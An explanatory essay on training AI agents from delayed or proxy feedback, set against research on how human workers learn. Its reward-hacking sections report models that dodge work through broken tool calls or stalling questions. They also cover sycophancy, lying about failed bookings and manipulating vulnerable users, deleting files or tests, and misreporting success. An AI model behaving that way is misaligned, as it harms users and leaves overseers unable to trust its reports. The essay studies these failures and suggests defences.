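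The training data came from old advertisements that had run with several texts but the same picture, title and target audience, which limited other causes of differences in clicks. Each text had at least 2,000 views. The texts formed about 7 million preference pairs, in which the one with the higher click-through rate counted as better. A reward model learned to predict which text was better, and reinforcement learning then trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

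The reward model picked the right text in only about 57% of new pairs. Chance explains some of the errors. A text with 2,000 views and a 3% click-through rate gets about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so chance often determines which of two similar texts gets more clicks. The signal was weak but still useful over millions of pairs.

In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the trained model or one that had only imitated good examples. The click-through rate rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers also created 18.5% more versions of their texts. The paper doesn't report whether people bought more.

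This was a single round of training on stored data. Jiang and colleagues suggest training the model on the results of its own advertisements, which would be on-the-job learning.

### Forecasts of events that later happened

Forecasting has the delay without the other two problems in their worst form. A forecast of an election hardly affects the election, so one result can score any number of different forecasts. The usual score is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is

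(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is smallest when the model states the true chance, so training rewards honest probabilities. The second part is luck, which the model can't control but which averages out over many events.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the median of seven forecasts by the trained model scored 0.190, where lower is better, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's own prices, set by people betting money, were still much more accurate, at 0.151. The researchers showed the model each training question only once, because with repeated passes it memorized the outcomes.

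In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), GRPO trained a 32-billion-weight model by comparing four of its forecasts for each event. All four shared the same outcome, so the comparison removed some of the luck. Training on 5,120 questions improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training.

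A dated news archive makes it possible to replay the search for evidence too. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let a model search only articles published by the date of each forecast. The model forecast the same event on several dates, and each forecast was scored against the eventual result, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. On new events, the outcome the model rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 41.6% before training. Training on several dates worked better than training on one.

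Those three experiments used events whose outcomes the researchers already knew, but *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used events whose outcomes were still unknown. Each evening, three small models forecast the answers to 500 questions due to resolve the next day, and the system stored their attempts. The following evening it looked up the results, calculated the rewards and updated the models' weights. Accuracy generally improved over eight days. But on average the system found no result for 35.65% of the questions at the scheduled time, so it discarded those questions. A repeat purchase takes up to three months rather than one day, so by the time the reward arrived, the stored attempt would come from a much older version of the model.

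The refund agent also lacks forecasting's main advantage, which is that a prediction doesn't affect the outcome, whereas the agent's reply may affect whether the customer returns. Even if the shop trained a model that perfectly predicted which customers would come back, the predictions wouldn't show which reply would have changed a customer's mind.

### AI-run shops

Researchers have so far used profit mainly to test AI shopkeepers, not to train them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers and could save notes between sessions. The shop lost money. Claude turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

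The feedback was often clear, but Claude didn't reliably learn from it. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting a discount meant for employees, Claude announced it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suggested reinforcement learning on business decisions as a possible remedy.

*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks in its second phase. Nobody had trained the model to run a shop, and too many things had changed to tell what caused the improvement. Anthropic had introduced newer Claude models, better tools, new instructions, more locations and a second AI agent as chief executive. The customers, who were Anthropic's own staff, had also grown tired of pressing for discounts.

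Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the AI chief executive, though the profit figures alone could have made the chief executive look like a success. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks that making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before answering a request helped more.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since opened larger shops. Its San Francisco shop was losing money in September 2026, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Its Stockholm café, run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini, opened in mid-April. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that within about a month the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup.

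Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café still wasn't profitable and made fewer than ten sales on most days. At ten customers a day, it would need 17 years to reach the 62,000 customers in the refund example. Some of Mona's mistakes were much easier to detect. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, apparently because it had forgotten its earlier orders. A program that compared each order with the stock list could have caught that the same day.

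## How models game the feedback they are trained on

Profit and repeat purchases arrive too late for most training, so companies use earlier proxies, such as clicks, accepted suggestions and customers' thanks. A proxy can track the real goal closely while the model's behaviour stays the same. But training changes that behaviour to raise the score, and some changes raise it without serving the goal, so reward hacking can start without any intention to cheat.

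Suppose 60% of customers thank the refund agent after an honest reply, and 95% after a promise of money that Finance hasn't approved. At first the agent makes such a promise only once in 1,000 cases, so counting thank-yous is a fair guide to its work. A common form of reinforcement learning moves the model towards

P_new(reply) ∝ P_old(reply) × e^(average reward / λ),

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. With a reward of 1 for thanks and λ = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of a false promise by e^3.5, or about 33. False promises go from 0.1% of replies to 3%, then 52%, then 97%. Over the same three rounds the average reward climbs from 0.60 to 0.94, so the agent appears to be improving.

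### When more optimisation makes the work worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used models from the GPT-3 family to measure what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 comparisons to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

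They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original:

- d(α − βd) when a program generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects the damage from over-optimisation. For the best-of-n method, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

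Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy's score is true quality plus well-behaved noise, optimising the score still raises true quality, though by less than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that either the noise was less well behaved or the proxy was wrong in some other way. The unapproved promises are an example of the second, because customers' thanks overrate them every time.

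*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, then worked out how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

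σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence from the original model, σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to any one request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. The logarithm grows very slowly. Leaving p and the constants aside, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles it, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted pattern closely.

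Feedback on the model's newest behaviour may help more than a larger amount of old feedback. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that over-optimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds of retraining the reward model on updated feedback. This supports Cursor's five-hour training cycle. But new feedback only corrects the reward model's mistakes about what people prefer, not people's own mistakes about the work.

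### Composer's broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Cursor found two cases of reward hacking while training Composer on programmers' reactions. In the first, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

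A simple example shows how a model could get more reward by making broken calls. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, an attempt with probability p of success earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. A broken call earns 0, so it is better in those cases. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

The other case was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask such questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking always remained the safer choice. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits had fallen steeply, and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

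In both cases, Composer could avoid a bad score by not doing the work. Cursor Tab also gets 0 for showing nothing, which is how it learns not to interrupt. But Composer's users had asked it to do something, so scoring inaction as 0 created a loophole. A shop would create a similar loophole if it excluded from training every case its refund agent passes to staff, because the agent could learn to pass on every difficult customer.

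### Flattery and manipulation

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were probably only part of the cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

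OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic update. None of them tested for sycophancy, the update did well on the other tests, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had served as a reward in training, so it was unlikely to reveal that those ratings were misleading.

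OpenAI has since said it will block releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B test results are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That change should help with advice users come to regret, but it may do less about flattery they go on enjoying.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of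 the trip.

In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and some rewarded the model for encouraging the habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their habit, while behaving properly with everyone else.

A model can learn this even when the other 98% of users give good feedback. Suppose encouragement gets a reward of +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else. Encouraging everyone would get an average reward of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so a model that treated all users alike would learn to stop. A model that can tell the groups apart can encourage only the vulnerable 2% and get +1 each time.

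The usual remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

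The users were simulated, and the experiment gave the model clear clues about who was easy to influence. Real users' histories also contain clues, though probably weaker. In the booking case, the agent can mislead any user, not just a vulnerable minority, because users can't see a tool error that the agent hides.

### False ratings

Users can also game the model. Williams and colleagues list malicious ratings as one way feedback goes wrong, though they didn't test it. A customer who wants undeserved refunds, for example, has a motive to give ratings that make a refund agent more generous.

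Such an attack is easier when feedback is scarce. If 5% of the desk's 300 daily customers leave a rating, the desk receives 15 ratings a day. Ten fake accounts that each add one glowing rating for a refund given without evidence would supply 40% of the total. Ten false ratings would have little effect on a provider with 5,000 such shops, which would receive 75,000 honest ones a day. But the attackers could concentrate on a rare situation, such as lost parcels for one expensive product, where they might supply most of the feedback. The experiment with 2% of users suggests that a model can learn a separate habit for such a narrow case.

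The shop could accept ratings only from customers with a real order and limit how much any one account's ratings count. It would be safer still not to use ratings to decide whether a refund was justified, because the customer has money at stake. Customers have less reason to lie when rating how clearly the agent explained itself.

### Cheating on tests and tasks

Agents also cheat when the reward comes from a program. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table shows some of the results for 20 models.

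| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little because the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences show that cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training capable agents. Rates also depend on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it examined in cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts. When asked afterwards, the models called this wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

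A low score can also mean that a model has learned what graders look for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this by training two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

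grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does.

The gap would be about zero for a model that ignored both parties and 100 points for one that always followed the grader. In versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. A late version's honesty also depended much more on whether the documents said that graders reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misconduct may therefore change only what the model expects graders to reward.

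Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned reward hacking during training also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. Further Anthropic research in August 2026 suggested the same, according to Faisal. An agent that is rewarded for exploiting one loophole may therefore become less trustworthy in general.

Reward hacking can even spread without any change to the weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Agents that learn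 from shared notes face the same risk, so an operator who finds a cheat should delete it from the notes, not just mark it as wrong.

### Do real users notice?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will complain, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

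That last point is true by definition, but its conclusion depends entirely on the "if" condition being met. Cursor's own examples only modestly support the rest of the argument, since it was monitoring that revealed the falling edit rate. Users do catch some cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 217 of them about reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how many cases users missed.

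Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to check 8,600 real programming sessions for such cases. In the public sessions, agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8% and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests had been converted, so a programmer who trusted the summary would have had no reason to complain.

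Cursor's argument therefore holds best for failures that users run into soon, such as code that crashes. It doesn't hold for failures they may not notice soon, such as a deleted test, a hidden booking error or a refund to the wrong card. With flattery, user feedback encourages the behavior, because users notice it and like it.

### Defences

Several signals are safer than one if they make different mistakes, but the way the shop combines them matters. Suppose the shop rewards the agent for customers' thanks and for passing a program's check that each promised refund matches an approved payment. A false promise scores 0.95 on thanks and 0 on the check, while an honest refusal scores 0.20 on thanks and 1 on the check. If thanks make up 60% of the reward, the false promise wins by 0.57 to 0.52. At 50%, it loses by 0.48 to 0.60. A slightly larger weight on thanks can therefore reverse what the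 agent learns. OpenAI believes its extra signal helped cause a similar reversal. It is safer to give no reward to a reply that fails the check, however pleased the customer is. The shop should also test the agent on at least one measure that training doesn't reward.

Delayed audits catch some problems that customers discover only later, but they can miss harm to a small group. If the agent mistreats 2% of customers, a random sample of 50 cases has a 36% chance of including none of them. With 200 cases, that chance falls to about 2%, but the auditor still has to recognise the harm, and even specialists sometimes fail to recognise serious problems. After one of its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment so severe.

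Tracking how often the agent takes certain actions requires little effort, and nobody has to judge individual cases. The refund desk could track the share of cases that end in a refund, a question, a transfer to staff or an invalid tool call. With 300 cases a day, a drop in the refund rate from 60% to 50% would be noticeable within a day or two. A change that affects only 2% of customers would involve about six cases a day, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. The rates also have to include cases that the shop leaves out of training, because Composer's broken calls were in examples left out of its training.

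Limiting each update keeps the model from changing much on little evidence. The usual limit is a penalty on KL divergence from an earlier version of the model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests letting the limit grow only with the logarithm of the amount of feedback.

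Such a limit does little against a narrow hack. If an agent goes from lying in 0.1% of cases to always lying to a particular 2% of customers, the average KL divergence is about 0.02 × log 1,000 ≈ 0.14. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers to every request gives a divergence of about 5.9, so a limit loose enough for useful learning would also allow the lies.

A model updated every five hours can change almost five times a day, and small changes add up, so the shop should compare each version with a fixed, audited version as well as with the previous one. It should also keep the audited version ready to restore. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o. With continuous updates, the last good version may be weeks old, and restoring it would discard everything useful the agent had learned since.

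## How human workers learn on the job

A new clerk at the refund desk gets much the same feedback as the AI agent. Customers thank the clerk for refunds that went to the wrong card, a supervisor checks only a few conversations, and nobody tells the clerk months later which customers came back. Most clerks still get better during their first year. Research in psychology and economics suggests that people learn less from the results of their work than we tend to assume, and a good deal from their colleagues.

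### Where experience teaches and where it misleads

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition works well. They expected to disagree when they compared their evidence, but mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that people develop trustworthy intuition only under two conditions:

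1. The environment is regular, so that signs a person could notice really do go with what is happening or about to happen.
2. The person has enough opportunity to learn those signs.

In one study, nurses who care for seriously ill newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs they relied on, some of which the medical literature hadn't yet described. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and led to a course for new nurses.

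People can't learn to predict share prices from public information, because the price would already reflect any sign that a share was about to rise. Long-term political forecasting seems just as hopeless, since experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. People can still learn when chance affects the results. Poker players improve because good bets win more often over many hands, even though any one may lose.

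The psychologist Robin Hogarth described learning environments as kind when they give accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked when the feedback is missing or biased (Learning Spy, *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, 2015). Weather forecasting is kind, because the next day's weather shows whether the forecast was right.

People can learn something false in a wicked environment. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A refund clerk could make a milder version of this mistake by answering curtly when they expect a customer to be difficult, then taking the customer's angry reply as confirmation. An AI agent that learned from the same conversation could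 draw the same wrong lesson.

People can't tell from how sure they feel whether their intuition comes from real skill. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could predict who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he stayed just as confident about each new candidate. He knew about this feedback and it was accurate, but it covered the candidates as a group and didn't show him what he had misread in any of them.

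Most professionals have expertise in some parts of their work but not in others. Auditors may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly. A refund clerk soon learns which order forms the software rejects, because the error message appears at once. But the clerk may never learn to spot a false claim, because nobody reports which accepted claims were false. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, urges engineers to build kind systems. A shop could make its refund desk kinder by investigating a random sample of claims and telling the clerk what it found.

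### Years of practice without better results

Psychotherapists are a good test of whether people learn from results, because some can see regular measurements of how their patients are doing. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) studied 170 therapists at an American university's counselling centre and 6,591 of their patients. Before each session, patients answered 45 questions about their symptoms, relationships and daily life, and therapists could see the scores immediately.

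Patients improved by an average of 0.94 standard deviations during treatment, but the therapists' results fell by 0.012 standard deviations a year, equivalent to one fewer success a year among 148 patients. About 39% of the therapists improved and 61% got worse, though most of these changes were small. The data covered under five years per therapist on average, so they are weaker evidence about whole careers. FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists a 2022 replication that largely found no link between experience and results.

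The study's figures suggest one reason why the scores didn't help more. Differences between therapists accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much patients improved. Suppose a therapist tries a new technique that adds 0.1 standard deviations to each patient's improvement. Individual improvements had a standard deviation of 1.10, so with the same error rates as in the repeat-purchase example, the therapist would need about

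n = 2 × 1.10² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,900

patients with each technique to detect the gain. The therapists in the study saw 39 patients on average, and the busiest saw 360. No therapist could have learned from the scores alone that such a technique worked.

Therapists did become slightly better at keeping patients past the second session, with the odds of an early departure falling by about 2% a year. This fits Hogarth's distinction, because therapists find out quickly and clearly when a patient doesn't return. But retention is only a proxy for successful treatment. Therapists who learned from it might become better at bringing patients back without becoming better at treating them, just as a chatbot trained to get heart reactions from users might get more of them without becoming more helpful.

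Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists in which most felt they were developing professionally. Yet Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018), in *The Question of Expertise in Psychotherapy*, write that average results across the field have stayed flat for more than fifty years.

Deliberate practice may work better than experience alone. *The role of deliberate practice* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) found that therapists who spent more time working specifically on their skills had better results, while years of experience made no significant difference. This analysis covered only 17 therapists with 1,632 clients, and it can't rule out that more dedicated therapists both practise more and treat clients better.

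Evidence on doctors is similar but harder to interpret. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed decades of research because some studies had suggested that doctors with more years in practice gave worse care. *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?* (2025) cites an American study in which older doctors' patients had higher mortality than younger doctors' patients in the same hospital. Doctors who treated large numbers of patients were an exception, so practice itself probably doesn't cause the harm. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* points out that years in practice combine ageing, outdated training, experience with patients and other factors that researchers can rarely separate.

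Surgeons do improve, at least for a while. According to *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, a review linked more operations and more years of practice to fewer complications and deaths, until the gains levelled off. Surgeons probably get faster and clearer feedback than psychotherapists. They see bleeding within seconds and many complications within days, and can often trace these problems to something that happened during the operation.

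### Feedback that makes people do worse

Giving people more feedback doesn't always help. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 measured effects of telling people how they were doing, based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with feedback would do better than about 66% of people without it.

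More than a third of the effects were negative, however. Neither chance nor the difference between praise and criticism could explain this. Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback changes what people pay attention to, directing them to the details of the task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves. They found that feedback became less effective as attention moved from the task towards the self. Kluger and DeNisi (1998) add in *Feedback Interventions* that thinking about oneself uses up mental resources needed for the work.

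A supervisor might keep the refund clerk's attention on the task by saying, "This order was paid by gift card, so check the payment line before you refund." Saying "You made more mistakes than anyone else this month" may leave the clerk worrying about keeping the job. Kluger and DeNisi wrote in 1996 that feedback is likely to produce impressive gains when the task is familiar and the feedback helps people learn, shows how far they are from the goal and doesn't draw their attention to themselves (quoted in Anthony, 2019, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*). They called their theory preliminary, and they still understood little about how the type of task affects the outcome.

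There is little reason to expect an AI agent to lose concentration through hurt pride, but feedback can make models worse for other reasons. When GPT-4 was asked to look for mistakes, for example, it replaced right answers with wrong ones. The practical advice is still much the same for people and models, which is to give feedback on the specific steps of the work. In Kara and Ersoy's experiment, a critique that followed the model's reasoning step by step worked much better than a pass-or-fail reward. The critique helped the model by showing which step was wrong. In Kluger and DeNisi's theory, such feedback also helps people by keeping their attention on the work.

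### Engineers who sat near their teammates

Office closures during the pandemic let researchers measure how much people learn from nearby colleagues. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a large American online retailer. Before the closures, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. The closures sent everyone home, so only the teams that had sat together lost their physical proximity.

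Colleagues reviewed and commented on each program, meaning one set of changes to the company's code. Before the closures, engineers who sat with their whole team received 23.9% more comments per program than those on split teams, a gap of 1.92 comments. Afterwards, the gap shrank to 0.57 comments per program. The preferred estimate, which compares each engineer's feedback before and after the closures, is that no longer sitting with teammates reduced feedback by 18.3%. Comments from people outside the team showed no such change, so differences in the kind of work probably don't explain the drop.

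Engineers who sat with their teams received more written feedback, partly because they asked 48% more follow-up questions. About half of the total effect came from these later exchanges. Being a ten-minute walk from teammates reduced feedback as much as living in another state did. Having even one distant teammate reduced the comments exchanged by people who still sat together, perhaps because the team moved its meetings online to include that person.

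Outside engineers judged that 76% of the comments in a sample were helpful and that 51% explained the reasons for a suggestion. The company didn't reward people for writing many comments, because they could too easily have gamed such a reward with superficial ones.

Code quality improved when the company later required three days a week in the office. Engineers whose teams were all in the same city became 2.2 percentage points less likely than those on scattered teams to add files that someone deleted within six months, compared with a usual rate of 15%. They also became 1.4 points less likely to introduce a bug that forced the company to undo the change at once, compared with a usual rate of 3.5%. Newer engineers improved the most.

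Some of the learning seems to have lasted. While everyone was working from home and getting similar amounts of feedback, engineers who had earlier sat with their teams were still 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce such bugs. The true effect may be smaller, because 3.1 points is very large compared with the usual rate of 3.5%, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. But whether a team sat together often depended on whether a nearby desk was free, and the quality of engineers' code rose with the number of months they had spent on teams that sat together.

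This teaching reduced senior engineers' own output. Before the closures, those who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main codebase than those on split teams. A typical engineer wrote about two. The company also lost many of the people it had trained. During the closures, 1.2% of engineers from teams that had sat together left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from split teams. By the end, almost a quarter of the first group had left, compared with a sixth of the second. A company that trains an AI agent doesn't face this risk in the same form, because a rival can't hire the agent away.

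Wage records suggest that learning from colleagues is common outside software as well. *Learning from Coworkers* (Jarosch, Oberfield and Rossi-Hansberg, 2021) used German data on everyone employed at a sample of workplaces to compare people with the same current wage, adjusting for age, education, occupation and time in the job. Its estimates imply that people whose coworkers in the same occupation earned 10% more had wages about 0.65% higher a year later and 2% higher ten years later. Coworkers who earned more than the person mattered three to five times as much as those who earned less, as one would expect if people learn mostly from those who know more.

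Wages measure learning only indirectly, and good employers may attract people whose pay would have risen anyway. But the pattern also held for people who moved to another workplace and for those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, so it is harder to attribute to one generous employer. Using a model that assumes a competitive labour market, Jarosch and colleagues estimate that the chance to learn from coworkers makes up 4% to 9% of workers' total compensation.

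### Human ways of learning and their AI equivalents

A new clerk can learn by watching an experienced one calm an angry customer. An AI agent can study far more cases by reading every conversation the shop has saved, but those records leave out much of what the clerk would see, such as a quick call to the warehouse or a pause to check the customer's history.

An agent can also ask questions, and embarrassment won't stop it. But training may teach it to ask at the wrong times. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Answers also take up people's time. If the refund agent asked about 5% of its 300 daily cases and each answer took four minutes, staff would spend an hour a day answering. A clerk would remember many of those answers the next day, but the agent would lose them unless the system saved them as notes or trained the agent on them.

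Software agents can practise on particular weaknesses better than people can. They can try the same repair eight times from an identical starting point, and a program can pick tasks that they sometimes fail. Picking tasks this way is more reliable than asking people where they are weak, since therapists often don't recognise which of their cases are going badly. The advantage mostly disappears when the work involves live conversation. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that therapists practise with actors or simulated cases, and the refund agent would need simulated customers, despite their faults.

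People also develop a sense of whether unfinished work is going well. Fire commanders usually consider a single plan, imagine how it would unfold, and change it if they foresee a problem. The closest AI equivalent is a critic, the second model that estimates the chance of success partway through a task. Developers can check its estimates against thousands of finished cases, a more thorough test than most people's hunches get. But a critic still needs a regular environment and correct results to learn from, or its estimates can be confident and wrong, as Kahneman's were about the officer candidates.

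Both a clerk and an AI agent can learn why something failed if someone takes the trouble to explain it. The agent can use the explanation immediately, but has more trouble than the clerk remembering it and applying it in the right cases later. The agent mainly makes up for this through pooled experience, since one provider could combine lessons from thousands of shops, while a clerk mostly knows one desk.

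### Which comparisons with people hold up

Patel's saxophone student learns in a kind environment, because a wrong note sounds wrong immediately. Much office work doesn't provide such quick feedback, so it is misleading to say that people learn from experience and AI models don't. A clerk who found out three months later which customers had returned would know little more than the agent would about which replies had kept them. The therapists had better feedback than the clerk would, but they still didn't improve on average.

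Machines may have an advantage when results are noisy, if they have enough cases. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1954 review by Paul Meehl of about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information. In a 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from the results of a personality test. A formula built to imitate a clinician was nearly always more accurate than that clinician, because people judged similar cases inconsistently.

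People do better than AI systems at learning when someone explains a mistake. At the online retailer, engineers got 1.92 extra comments on each of two programs a month, or about four comments totalling some 60 written words. Their code was still better after the extra feedback stopped, though spoken advice would add to that total and the engineers already knew a lot about software. In Tablan and colleagues' bank experiment, saved corrections didn't help the agent with new tasks, though each task depended on its own rule. The small model that Stephan and colleagues tested had the opposite problem of applying instructions where they didn't belong.

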